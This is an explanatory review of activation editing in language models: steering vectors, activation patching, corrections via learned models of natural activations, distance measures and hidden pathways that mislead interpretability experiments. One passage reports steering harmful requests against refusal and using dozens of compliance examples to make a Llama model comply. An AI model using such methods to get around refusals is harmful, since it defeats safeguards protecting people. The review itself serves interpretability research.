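# Correcting edited neural network activations with learned models of their natural distribution

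## Activations, edits and corrections

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers, called an activation, to the next. A language model, which predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, has one activation for every token position at every layer. The network computes these numbers from its input and the weights that training produced, and nobody chose what the numbers stand for.

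Researchers often edit a network's activations to learn what they encode or to change how the network behaves. They pause the computation partway, change some of the numbers, and run the remaining layers on the changed values. But the network may never produce such values by itself. One way to correct this is to use a second model, which has learned what the network's activations normally look like, to move the edited activation back towards them. This correction may also undo the edit.

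### The residual stream

Most of this editing happens in transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description of them that later work on editing mostly takes for granted. The model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. Each layer takes the current vector as input, computes something from it (drawing also on the vectors of earlier tokens) and adds the result back. Layers only ever add. At any depth, then, the vector equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far:

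h = embedding + output of layer 1 + … + output of layer ℓ

Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, a linear map turns it into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a higher logit means a more probable next token.

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream. Anything a researcher adds at one layer therefore stays in the sum, and every later layer receives it unless one of them adds its negative. This means a single change in the middle of the network can reach the output.

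### Steering

Steering is the simplest edit. It adds a fixed vector v, multiplied by a strength α, to the activation h:

h becomes h + αv

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, built such vectors from a single pair of prompts. They ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate", and subtracted the second activation from the first at the same layer. Then they added the difference while the model continued the prompt "I hate you because". The unedited model produced an insult, while the steered model produced "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

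A vector computed from one pair of prompts is noisy, since "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment. The more common method averages over many prompts, setting v to the mean activation on prompts that show the target property minus the mean on prompts that lack it. The result is called a difference-in-means vector. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) applies this method directly to the residual stream.

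*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy example in which activations have four entries. Inputs of class A produce [1, 0, 1, 0] or [0, 1, 1, 0], with mean [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0]. Inputs of class B produce [0, 0, 1, 0] or [0, 0, 1, 1], with mean [0, 0, 1, 0.5]. Subtracting the class B mean from the class A mean gives the vector from B to A, [0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5]. Adding this vector at strength 1 to the first class B activation gives [0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5].

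### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run of the same network. *PatchLens* (2026) explains the method to non-experts as three passes. In the first two, the model completes the source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", with "Paris" and the target prompt, "The Colosseum is in", with "Rome". In the third, the model runs on the target prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the activation at one layer and one token position with the one saved from the source run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", the overwritten activation carried information about which landmark the sentence named. Researchers usually repeat this across many layers and positions to find where that information is.

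The choice of source prompt determines what the experiment tests. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that an activation on the Colosseum prompt holds many facts, including that the language is English, that the sentence states a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Patching from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark and keeps the other facts fixed, while patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt changes the language.

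A patch can also replace only part of an activation, such as a few directions or a single entry. For example, if the source activation is [1, 0] and the target activation is [0, 1], patching the first entry gives [1, 1]. This equals the target plus [1, 0], so patching and steering can both be written as h + δ, where δ is the change made by the edit. Steering uses the same δ for every input, while in patching δ depends on the two prompts.

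### Control and explanation

People make these edits either to control a model, for instance to make it less toxic, or to test a claim about its mechanism. One such claim is that a certain direction in the middle layers carries the landmark's identity and that later layers use it to produce the city. The two purposes are easy to confuse because the operation on h is the same.

Control succeeds when the output changes as intended and little else gets worse. Turner and colleagues tested steering by this standard. Steering with a vector for weddings raised the share of completions with wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90% at the best layer. On a standard set of prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, steering lowered the average toxicity score of OPT, an open language model, from 0.134 to 0.112, while a measure of disfluency rose from 8.9 to 13.8. Whether the lower toxicity justifies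 the added disfluency depends on the application, not on how the network produced the milder text. Turner and colleagues even count a departure from normal operation as a possible advantage. A model trained on eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians may have what it needs to write eloquent mathematical prose. Because the training text never combined the two, perhaps no prompt would bring out such prose, but steering might.

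An explanation has to meet a different standard because it is a claim about the unedited network. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two such claims. Copying an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether the activation is necessary for the behaviour. Both inferences assume that the edited state is realistic for the network, an assumption that Grant and colleagues describe as pervasive and often untested. If the state is unrealistic, the edit may have changed the output through a mechanism the network does not otherwise use.

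An improvement in a model's output does not establish what an edit controls. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) steered four language models on multiple-choice questions about social norms. They built the steering vector with the options lettered A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. Under that lettering, steering raised the preference for the intended answer by 4.63 on a log-likelihood scale. They then kept the vector but reassigned the letters, so that A meant normal, B expected and C taboo. Steering still raised the preference for the originally correct letters by 3.07, but it lowered the preference for the correct meaning by 0.97. Much of the apparent moral judgement was therefore a push towards particular letters. On another dataset of social judgements, the vectors followed meaning more than letters, so the result does not count against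 steering in general. Correcting the edited activations would not have revealed the letter effect, because the fault lay in the choice of vector.

### Why edits produce unnatural activations

The entries of an activation do not vary independently. They all come from one computation on one input, so some combinations of values occur and others never do. An edit changes some entries and leaves the rest as they were.

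In both toy examples, the edit produces an activation unlike any natural one. In the steering case, every natural activation contains only zeros and ones, but the steered one is [0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5]. Its fourth entry is negative because the steering vector subtracts the average value of that entry in class B, and the entry was already 0 in this activation. For the patching case, suppose that natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The source [1, 0] and the target [0, 1] both lie on the edge of the disc, but the patched vector [1, 1] has length 1.41 and lies outside it. Each entry has an ordinary value, but no natural activation combines them. Grant and colleagues prove that patching can have this effect when natural activations fill a region of almost any shape, except a box whose sides line up with the patched entries.

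Patching a whole activation avoids this problem because the inserted vector occurred on the source run. However, the activations around it come from a different prompt, and a correction that processes one activation at a time cannot detect the resulting mismatch between positions.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves under mild assumptions that a steered activation almost surely equals no activation that any prompt produces. Prompts are strings of discrete tokens, so the activations they produce are isolated points in a continuous space, and a shift by v will miss all of them with probability one. The paper concludes that controlling a model through its activations is not evidence about the computations it can carry out under ordinary prompting. This caution seems right, but the theorem alone gives it less support than it seems to, because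 an activation that differs from a natural one by only a millionth also counts as unreachable. In practice, it matters how far the edited activation lies from the region where natural activations are common, which the literature calls the manifold, and whether later layers respond differently at that distance.

### What happens when the edit is strong

The effect of steering on later layers is often visible in the text the model writes. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) reports a small dose-response experiment on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, using messages that called for acknowledgement and no feedback. Without steering, 65% of the replies complied. This rose to 82% at strength 0.5 and 98% at strength 1, where the added vector is as long as an average activation. At 1.5, the replies became incoherent. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues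 (2026) observe that a steering vector often has to be at least as long as the activation before it works. In one of their examples, a vector meant to bring up scientific testing methods made the model repeat "the determination of the method for the determination of the method".

Loops of that kind can score well on perplexity, a common automatic measure of fluency. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts a text, so lower is usually better. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), a tenfold increase in steering strength lowered the perplexity of one small Gemma model's output from 60.5 to 19.6, because the text had become repetitive and therefore easy to predict.

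Strong steering may garble text because later layers receive inputs unlike the inputs they received in training and handle them unreliably. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes this in its model of steering. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) provides some experimental support by comparing two routes between concepts such as days of the week. Moving the activation in a straight line took it far from the manifold of natural activations, while following a curve fitted to natural activations gave outputs closer to those of the unedited model.

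A strong edit can also make the output independent of the prompt. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) shows that this happens as α grows without limit and every position receives the vector. A transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before it computes the logits, so once αv is large enough, h makes up a negligible share of the rescaled sum. Even a weak edit adds some error. The paper proves for a simplified model that average prediction error grows with the square of α near zero, and reports the same shape in real language models.

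The two mechanisms need different corrections. If the edit has only moved the activation outside its natural distribution, moving it a short way back may be enough. But if v is so large that it obscures the prompt's information in h, the correction has to shrink v relative to h, which weakens the edit itself.

### Correcting the edited activation

All the remedies considered here follow one scheme:

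h → h + δ → P(h + δ)

The network computes an activation h, and the researcher adds an edit δ. A correction P then maps the edited activation h + δ to a more typical one, and the remaining layers take P(h + δ) as input. Papers often call P a projection onto the manifold, though P doesn't have to return the nearest natural activation.

The literature describes three families of P. An autoencoder maps the edited activation to a restricted code and reconstructs it from that code, which removes whatever the code cannot represent. A diffusion denoiser, such as the Generative Latent Prior (GLP) of Luo and colleagues, mixes random noise into the edited activation and then removes it in steps, using a network trained on natural activations. A conditional sampler draws a new, natural-looking activation given the value the edit was meant to set.

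These differ in what information P receives. GLP receives only h + δ. It has no access to the original h and cannot tell which part of its input a researcher added on purpose and which part is a side effect. The added noise also hides part of h + δ, and Luo and colleagues suggest that conditioning the denoiser on a noise-free copy of its input could reduce that loss. With a conditional sampler, somebody has to decide and state explicitly what to hold fixed.

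In the disc example, the patch set the first entry to 1 and produced [1, 1], which lies outside the disc. The nearest natural point, about [0.71, 0.71], keeps part of the patch but also changes the second entry, which was meant to stay fixed. The only natural point that keeps the full patched value is [1, 0], but this is the source activation, so nothing of the target remains. The point [0, 1] is also natural, but it is the unedited target activation. All three points would pass a test of typicality.

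P is trained to make activations typical, but an edit deliberately changes what the network would have done. When P(h + δ) looks natural, the correction may have preserved the researcher's change or replaced it with something typical.

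## What it means for an activation to be on the manifold

Papers on editing and correction usually say that an activation should stay on, or return to, the manifold, but they mean different things by the word. *Why Steering Works* assumes that natural activations lie on or near some manifold and does not specify its shape. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* fits its manifold to the values of one concept, such as the days of the week, so an ordinary activation for "Rome" lies off it. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) trains an autoencoder and defines the manifold as the set of vectors that its decoder can output. Under that definition, every reconstruction is on the manifold, even if the autoencoder reconstructs activations poorly.

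### Four properties

At least four properties go by the name "on-manifold":

- An activation is *reachable* if some prompt produces it exactly.
- It is *typical* if it lies where most natural activations lie.
- It is *natural for a class* if it resembles the activations the network produces when some variable has a given value, for example when the landmark is in Paris.
- It is *natural in context* if it fits the prompt around it, including the activations at other token positions.

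An activation can easily have one of these properties without another. The table applies them to the earlier patching example, in which a researcher runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and wants it to answer "Paris".

| Activation | Reachable | Typical | Natural for "Paris" | Natural in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved from the Eiffel Tower prompt and inserted whole | yes | yes | yes | no |
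| The same, with a tiny random shift | almost surely not | yes | yes | no |
| The Colosseum activation, left unedited | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Produced by a prompt of random characters, in that prompt | yes | no | no | yes |

The unedited activation has every desired property except the one the edit was meant to add. A correction that always returned the unedited activation would therefore score very well on any test that didn't check whether the result belonged to the intended class.

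Whether an activation is natural in context also depends on how much of the context one holds fixed. A language model computes its activations deterministically, so if the whole prompt is fixed, the unedited activation is the only natural one at each layer and position. Every edit is then unnatural, and the only perfect correction is to undo it. Naturalness in context becomes a useful property once one specifies which facts about the context should stay the same (for example, that the language is English and the sentence states a location) and which fact the edit may change.

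### Why no prompt produces a steered activation

Mishra and colleagues' theorem about steered activations concerns only reachability. It extends a result by Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), who proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost surely give different last-token activations in an unedited network.

Both proofs treat activations as functions of the network's weights, written θ. Take two prompts s and s′. Let h̃(s; θ) be the steered activation on the first and h(s′; θ) the natural activation on the second, and consider the squared distance between them:

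g(θ) = ‖h̃(s; θ) − h(s′; θ)‖²

The two activations match when g(θ) = 0. If the network's components are smooth enough, g is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. A single setting of the weights at which g is positive rules out the first possibility.

This is easy for a steering vector drawn at random, independently of the weights. When the vector is zero, the steered activation is a natural one, and Nikolaou and colleagues had already constructed weights that separate any two prompts. A difference-in-means vector is harder because it depends on the weights. Mishra and colleagues construct suitable weights by hand, for instance by setting everything except the embeddings to zero.

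Random initialisation draws the weights from a distribution with a density, so they have probability zero of landing in any given set of volume zero. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that this remains true after any finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. There are only countably many prompts, so if a match with each one has probability zero, a match with at least one of them also has probability zero.

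For difference-in-means vectors, the proof assumes that each contrast set has at least two prompts, that the prompts vary in length, and that no token position has the same token in every prompt of a set. Strictly, the last condition fails for chat models, because their prompts all contain the same template tokens. This probably doesn't matter, since subtracting one mean from the other cancels any token that both sets share.

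Someone who knows both prompts can still make their activations match at one position by using the difference between those activations as the steering vector. Mishra and colleagues prove that the two runs then almost surely differ at the next position. So an activation can be reachable on its own even when the sequence of activations containing it is not.

Nikolaou and colleagues designed an algorithm called SipIt to recover a prompt from its activations. It tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position until one reproduces the activation there, fixes that token, and moves on to the next position. Mishra and colleagues ran it on three chat models of roughly a billion parameters or fewer, using ten harmful requests, steered against refusal, and ten ordinary questions, steered towards an "evil" persona. SipIt recovered the prompts from natural activations but failed at the first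 token on every steered run. When the researchers instead took the nearest token at each position, they mostly recovered the original prompt, and the model answered it normally.

SipIt considers only prompts of the original length, so a second search used longer ones, with up to 64 examples of compliance before a harmful request. With 32 or more examples, the Llama model began to comply. But its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples, which suggests that the prompt and the steering vector produced similar behaviour in different ways. Both searches cover only a tiny share of possible prompts, so the general claim depends on the proof.

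The proof assumes exact real numbers, which computers can only approximate. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, points out that arguments of this kind also leave out gradient clipping and low-precision training. In von Strauss's tests on LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, no two prompts had the same last-token activation at full precision or 8 bits, but a small number did at 4 bits.

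Some long prompts must end in the same activation at higher precision too, because a vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers can take at most 2^65,536 values, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows more 4,000-token prompts than that. On a real machine, the theorem alone therefore cannot prove that a particular steered activation has no matching prompt. However, the distances Mishra and colleagues measured were far larger than rounding error, and they got similar results with a 4-bit Llama model.

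### What a correction can restore

Because prompts are countable, the activations they produce form a countable set of points, which has no volume. A sampler that draws from a continuous distribution, such as a diffusion model starting from Gaussian noise, therefore has probability zero of producing one of them. In exact arithmetic, its output is as unreachable as the edited activation it was meant to correct. The sampler can only return the activation to a region of high probability density, whereas copying an activation that the network has computed, as whole-activation patching does, guarantees that the result is reachable.

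Steered activations are unreachable because tokens are discrete, and this has no direct bearing on whether later layers process them normally. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) shows that the layers themselves hardly restrict what a transformer can produce if its inputs can be any vectors, not just the embeddings of real tokens. A typical layer computes x + f(LN(x)), where LN rescales its input to a standard size. To produce a target y, the layer needs an input x that equals y − f(LN(x)). Because LN bounds the input to f, it also bounds the output of f, so the map from x to y − f(LN(x)) sends a large enough ball into itself. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that such an x exists. The same holds for stacks of layers.

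Density is a better target, but in high dimensions the point of highest density can be far from nearly all samples. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) discusses the standard example, a Gaussian distribution. Its density is highest at the centre, but with unit variance in each of D dimensions, nearly all samples lie at a distance of about √D from the centre. In 4,096 dimensions, that distance is 64. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) illustrates this with a Gaussian centred on a plain grey image. The grey image has the highest density, but the samples never look like it.

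That paper therefore tests whether an input belongs to the *typical set*, the points whose log-density is close to the average log-density of samples. If natural activations resembled such a Gaussian, a correction that moved each activation to the point of highest density would always return the mean. This would erase the edit and everything else specific to that activation, and the result would lie outside the typical set.

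### How patching leaves a class region

Naturalness for a class is the property in the coordinate-patching proof of Grant and colleagues. They call an edited activation divergent if it lies outside the region of natural activations for the class that the edit was meant to produce. Suppose that this region is a disc with centre c and radius r. Write the source activation as c + u and the target as c + v, where u and v have length at most r. A patch that takes the first coordinate from the source and the second from the target gives

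c + (u₁, v₂)

The squared distance of this point from the centre is u₁² + v₂², so the point lies outside the disc when u₁² + v₂² > r². In the earlier example, which combined [1, 0] and [0, 1] into [1, 1], the patched point is √2 times the radius from the centre, the farthest it can be.

The general proof starts with a region that no patch can leave. Any combination of values that the coordinates take separately in the region can be built by starting from an activation in the region with the first value and patching in the others one at a time. No step leaves the region, so the region contains every such combination. If it is also convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes.

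The theorem guarantees that some pair of activations produces a point outside, but it doesn't establish how many pairs do or how far out the points lie. If we draw the source and target uniformly from a disc, about 9% of patches land outside it. In a ball with 4,096 dimensions, patching half the coordinates produces a point outside the ball about half the time, but usually by less than 1% of the radius. A patched point may also land in another class's disc, where it would be typical overall but unnatural for the intended class. We need experiments to find how far outside real edits land, and the answer depends on the measure used.

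### Measures of distance

*Mahalanobis distance* compares one activation h with the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of a set of natural activations:

d(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Mahalanobis distance measures distance in each direction relative to how much natural activations vary in that direction. A small step in a direction where they hardly vary can therefore count for more than a large step in one where they vary a lot. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) uses this distance to test whether an activation is natural for a class. The method models two separate distributions, one for activations from prompts that show a target behaviour and one for activations from prompts that lack it, and accepts an activation if its distance is below the 95th percentile. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, uses the same distance to flag suspicious patches in reward models, which are networks that score a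 language model's answers.

Mahalanobis distance is zero at the mean, so a test that sets only an upper limit on the distance accepts the mean even when the mean is atypical. The distance also depends only on the distribution's mean and covariance. If natural activations form two clusters, the point halfway between them has a low distance even though no activations lie there.

*Fréchet distance* compares two sets of activations, for example corrected ones and natural ones. It fits a Gaussian to each and computes

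D² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Since only means and covariances enter the formula, two sets of quite different shape can have a distance of zero.

Language models respond to differences that such measures leave out. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, drew synthetic activations from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as natural ones, so the Fréchet distance between the two sets was close to zero. They ran both sets through the layers of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The natural activations generally grew in length from layer to layer, while the synthetic ones shrank at many layers.

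A simple threshold on this growth separated the two kinds well. Finlayson and colleagues scored it by AUROC, the probability that a measure ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the best layer, the AUROC was 0.983 for Llama, 0.997 for OLMo and 0.965 for Qwen, but it was near chance at the last layers of Llama and Qwen. They also shuffled natural activations so that each entry came from a different activation. This is an extreme form of coordinate patching, since every entry has a natural value and only the combinations are new. Growth separated most of the shuffled activations even more clearly, with an AUROC of 1.000 at some Llama layers.

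*Earth Mover's Distance* (EMD) does not reduce a set to its mean and covariance. It treats the two sets as piles of earth and finds the cheapest way to turn one into the other:

EMD = min over γ of Σ γᵢⱼ ‖pᵢ − qⱼ‖

Here γᵢⱼ is the share of mass moved from activation pᵢ in one set to activation qⱼ in the other. Even two finite samples from the same distribution have an EMD above zero, so a measured EMD needs a baseline, which is the EMD between two sets of natural activations.

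Grant and colleagues applied EMD in this way to three methods. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they added mean-difference vectors at four token positions in each of 100 contexts. They also passed 2,000 of the model's activations through a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rebuilds each activation from a few features in a large learned dictionary. In a 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama, they examined 1,000 edits made with Boundless Distributed Alignment Search. This method learns a rotation that should make certain coordinates represent one variable. It rotates the activations, swaps those coordinates between two runs, and rotates back.

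For all three methods, the distance from the natural distribution exceeded the baseline. Grant and colleagues do not think this invalidates the methods, since some divergence is harmless. The SAE result is the most relevant to correction because reconstruction is one of the remedies for unnatural edits. Nobody had edited those activations, so reconstruction alone moved them away from the natural distribution.

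EMD weights all directions equally, so a shift along a direction with little natural variation adds almost nothing to the total, even if later layers depend heavily on that direction. More seriously, like Fréchet distance, EMD compares whole sets of activations and ignores which activation belongs to which prompt.

A correction could misplace every edit it receives and still score perfectly on EMD, Fréchet distance and Mahalanobis distance. Suppose that someone records one activation from each of a thousand prompts and then shuffles the activations randomly among the prompts. The set has not changed, so its EMD and Fréchet distance from the original set are exactly zero. Each activation is also still reachable and has the same Mahalanobis distance as before. But nearly every prompt now has another prompt's activation, and if the originals carried an edit, it is no longer where the researcher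 put it. Detecting this requires comparing each corrected activation with its own prompt and with the change the researcher intended there.

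## When an unnatural activation misleads an experiment

Two edited activations can lie equally far from the natural distribution and still affect an experiment differently, because one departure may have no effect on later layers while the other has a large effect. Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless if it has no effect on later layers. They call it pernicious if it produces the expected output through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use, or if it changes behaviour in contexts the experiment didn't test. They stress that the harm depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support.

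### Departures that later layers ignore

Suppose the next layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and an edit adds a vector v with Wv = 0. Then W(h + v) = Wh, so the edit has no effect beyond that point. The vectors v with Wv = 0 form the null space of W. For example, if W has rows [1, −1] and [2, −2], adding [1, 1] to any activation leaves the product unchanged.

Grant and colleagues extend the idea from a matrix to any function ψ, which usually stands for all the remaining layers. The behavioural null-space of ψ on a set X of activations is

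N(ψ, X) = {v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X}

An edit can also be harmless because a later layer depends only on coarse features of its input. Suppose the layer depends only on the sign of one coordinate, which normally rises and falls with a second. If both coordinates are large and positive, copying a small positive value into the first creates a pair of values that never occurs naturally, but the layer's output doesn't change because the sign is still positive.

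Whether such an edit is harmless still depends on the claim. In the matrix example, adding [1, 1] contributes 1 and −1 to the first row's sum. These cancel, so a claim about the whole product still holds, but a claim about what one weight contributes does not. In a conference talk, Grant and colleagues distinguish between claiming to have found *a* pathway that performs some function and claiming to have found *the* pathway. An edit that works through an unusual pathway can support the first claim but mislead about the second.

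### Hidden pathways

A hidden pathway is a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural activations but becomes active and affects the output after an edit. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) gave an early example in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. Their toy network takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, so the output equals x. The first value varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second can affect the output but is 0 for every input, so only the third carries x to the output.

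We now run the network on 1 and patch in information from a run on 5. Patching the third value gives (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5. Patching along the direction that weights the first two values equally gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5. The second patch turns a difference in the first value, which the network ignores, into a change in the second value, which never normally changes. Someone who saw only the output could conclude that the first two values carry the signal.

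Moving each patched activation to the nearest natural one would remove only part of the misleading effect, and it would also remove part of the genuine one. Makelov and colleagues don't test this correction, but its result can be calculated. Natural activations lie on the line (t, 0, t). The point on this line nearest to the misleading patch is (2, 0, 2), with output 2, and the point nearest to the genuine patch is (3, 0, 3), with output 3. The correction therefore keeps a quarter of the misleading effect and only half of the genuine one. The genuine patch also starts farther from the line, at a distance of 2.83 against 2.45, so a distance threshold could reject it and accept the misleading patch.

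Makelov and colleagues report a similar case in GPT-2 small. Given a sentence that introduces Mary and John and breaks off as John hands something over, the model names Mary as the recipient. The researchers looked for a direction that encodes which name came first, using distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching along it produces the desired answer. In one layer's MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately, patching the learned direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP activation increased that preference by 8%. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore, the reduction shrank to 13.5%, so most of the effect depended on a component that cannot influence the output by itself.

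*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the word "illusion". It shows that the genuine direction in the toy network fails the same diagnostic. When the part of that direction that the network ignores is removed, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. The reply also considers the GPT-2 result too weak to count, since the patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share such a signal, so a patch to a single component matters if it removes about half of the model's preference, even if the answer rarely changes.

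The first objection seems right about the diagnostic. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that the distinction between faithful and misleading directions is artificial in the toy network, because rotating the hidden coordinates can exchange their roles. Even so, a successful patch doesn't establish the network's normal mechanism. If the patch activates something that was inactive, it shows how the network can respond, but the researcher still needs other evidence about how the network responds to ordinary inputs.

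Patching a learned part of an activation can even have a larger effect than patching the whole. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove that, to first order, the effects of patching orthogonal parts add up to the effect of patching the whole activation, so one part can exceed the whole only if the remainder moves the output in the opposite direction. In the GPT-2 example, the remainder would have to do so by about 55 percentage points. They also found that training DAS to match the network's own effect, rather than to maximize the effect, removed most of the excess. A large effect from a learned direction is therefore weak evidence that the direction isolates the network's own variable.

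### Do real edits use hidden pathways?

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows which edits succeed for the right reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore planted hidden pathways in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit responds to one direction in a later layer, and its threshold is above the highest value that any benchmark prompt produces, so it activates only if an edit pushes the activation past that threshold. Switching the units off then shows whether a successful edit depended on them.

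Distance from the natural distribution did not identify the misleading successes. On a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", two common distance measures had AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46, worse than chance. The edits that succeeded through a planted pathway were, if anything, closer to natural activations than the genuine successes. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, typical-looking edit change the model's choice, while a genuine success often needs a larger one. In the toy network of Makelov and colleagues, the misleading patch is also closer to natural activations than the genuine one.

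A test of later layers worked better. Liu and Chen reran each edit while keeping every later MLP unit they examined within its range in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The test identified misleading successes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway drove individual units out of range. On the three larger models, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 when each unit stayed in range and only their combination was new.

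Training an edit made the problem worse. On the same pronoun task, when the planted pathways drove individual units out of range, 81–100% of DAS's successes relied mainly on them. This shows that optimisation will use a convenient hidden pathway, but not that ordinary models contain many. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes from standard patching, mean-difference edits and DAS depended heavily on out-of-range units. The exception was a version of DAS that Liu and Chen barred from using the most important directions. When they excluded only a few directions, about 30% of its successes on a subject–verb agreement task in Qwen2.5-7B depended heavily on out-of-range units.

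These low rates are encouraging for standard edits, but the check reliably detects only one kind of misleading success. In the models with planted pathways, it caught 80–94% of the misleading successes that used out-of-range units, but at most 2.6% of those that used unusual combinations of ordinary values. If real hidden pathways mostly use such combinations, the check would have missed nearly all of them.

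### A circuit small enough to check

Grant and colleagues illustrate hidden pathways with a circuit small enough to calculate by hand. It uses the four-entry activations from the earlier steering example and feeds them into three units:

- Unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- Unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- Unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

ReLU returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise. The circuit adds the three units to get a score and assigns the input to class A if the score is above 0. Each class has two natural activations. The edit again adds the mean-difference vector δ = [0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5] to a class B activation.

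| Activation | Entries | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | [1, 0, 1, 0] | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A2 | [0, 1, 1, 0] | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B1 | [0, 0, 1, 0] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | [0, 0, 1, 1] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 + δ | [0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5] | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 + δ | [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5] | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits switch the decision to class A, so a researcher who recorded only decisions would count both as successes. But B1 + δ switches the decision entirely through unit 3, which is inactive for all four natural activations. Unit 3 becomes active here because it subtracts the fourth entry, which is negative, and this adds 0.5 to its input.

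Grant and colleagues conclude that the edit crosses the decision boundary only by activating an off-manifold circuit. Their numbers support this for B1 but not for B2. After the edit, B2 produces unit values of 0.25, 0 and 0, the same values as A1, so no later layer could distinguish the two.

Even so, the edit of B2 could mislead someone about how the entries activate unit 1. In A1, the first entry alone takes the unit over its threshold. In B2 + δ, the first two entries only bring the unit to its threshold, and the 0.25 above it comes from the fourth entry, which is always 0 in class A. The edit is therefore potentially harmful to a claim about the units' inputs, though harmless to one about the layers after them.

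### Changes that appear only in some contexts

An edit can also leave the output unchanged in the contexts a researcher tests and change it elsewhere. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. To produce one, they extend the circuit with a third class, C, and a number c that represents the context. The final layer now computes three scores and picks the highest:

- Class A: unit 1 + unit 2 + half of unit 3
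- Class B: 0.25
- Class C: unit 3 + c − 1

For B1 + δ, the scores are 0.25, 0.25 and c − 0.5. The circuit breaks ties in favour of the earlier class, so it outputs A when c is at most 0.75. Above 0.75, it outputs C, because unit 3 already contributes 0.5 of the 1.25 that class C needs.

In the natural cases, unit 3 is inactive and class C scores c − 1, so class C wins only when c exceeds 1.25, or 1.5 for A2. Grant and colleagues put this threshold at c = 1, but class C's score there is 0, which is below class B's constant 0.25. When c is between 0.75 and 1.25, the edited activation therefore produces an answer that no natural activation would. An experiment with c fixed at 0.5 would not reveal this. B2 + δ has no such hidden effect, because it gives the final layer the same values as A1 in every context.

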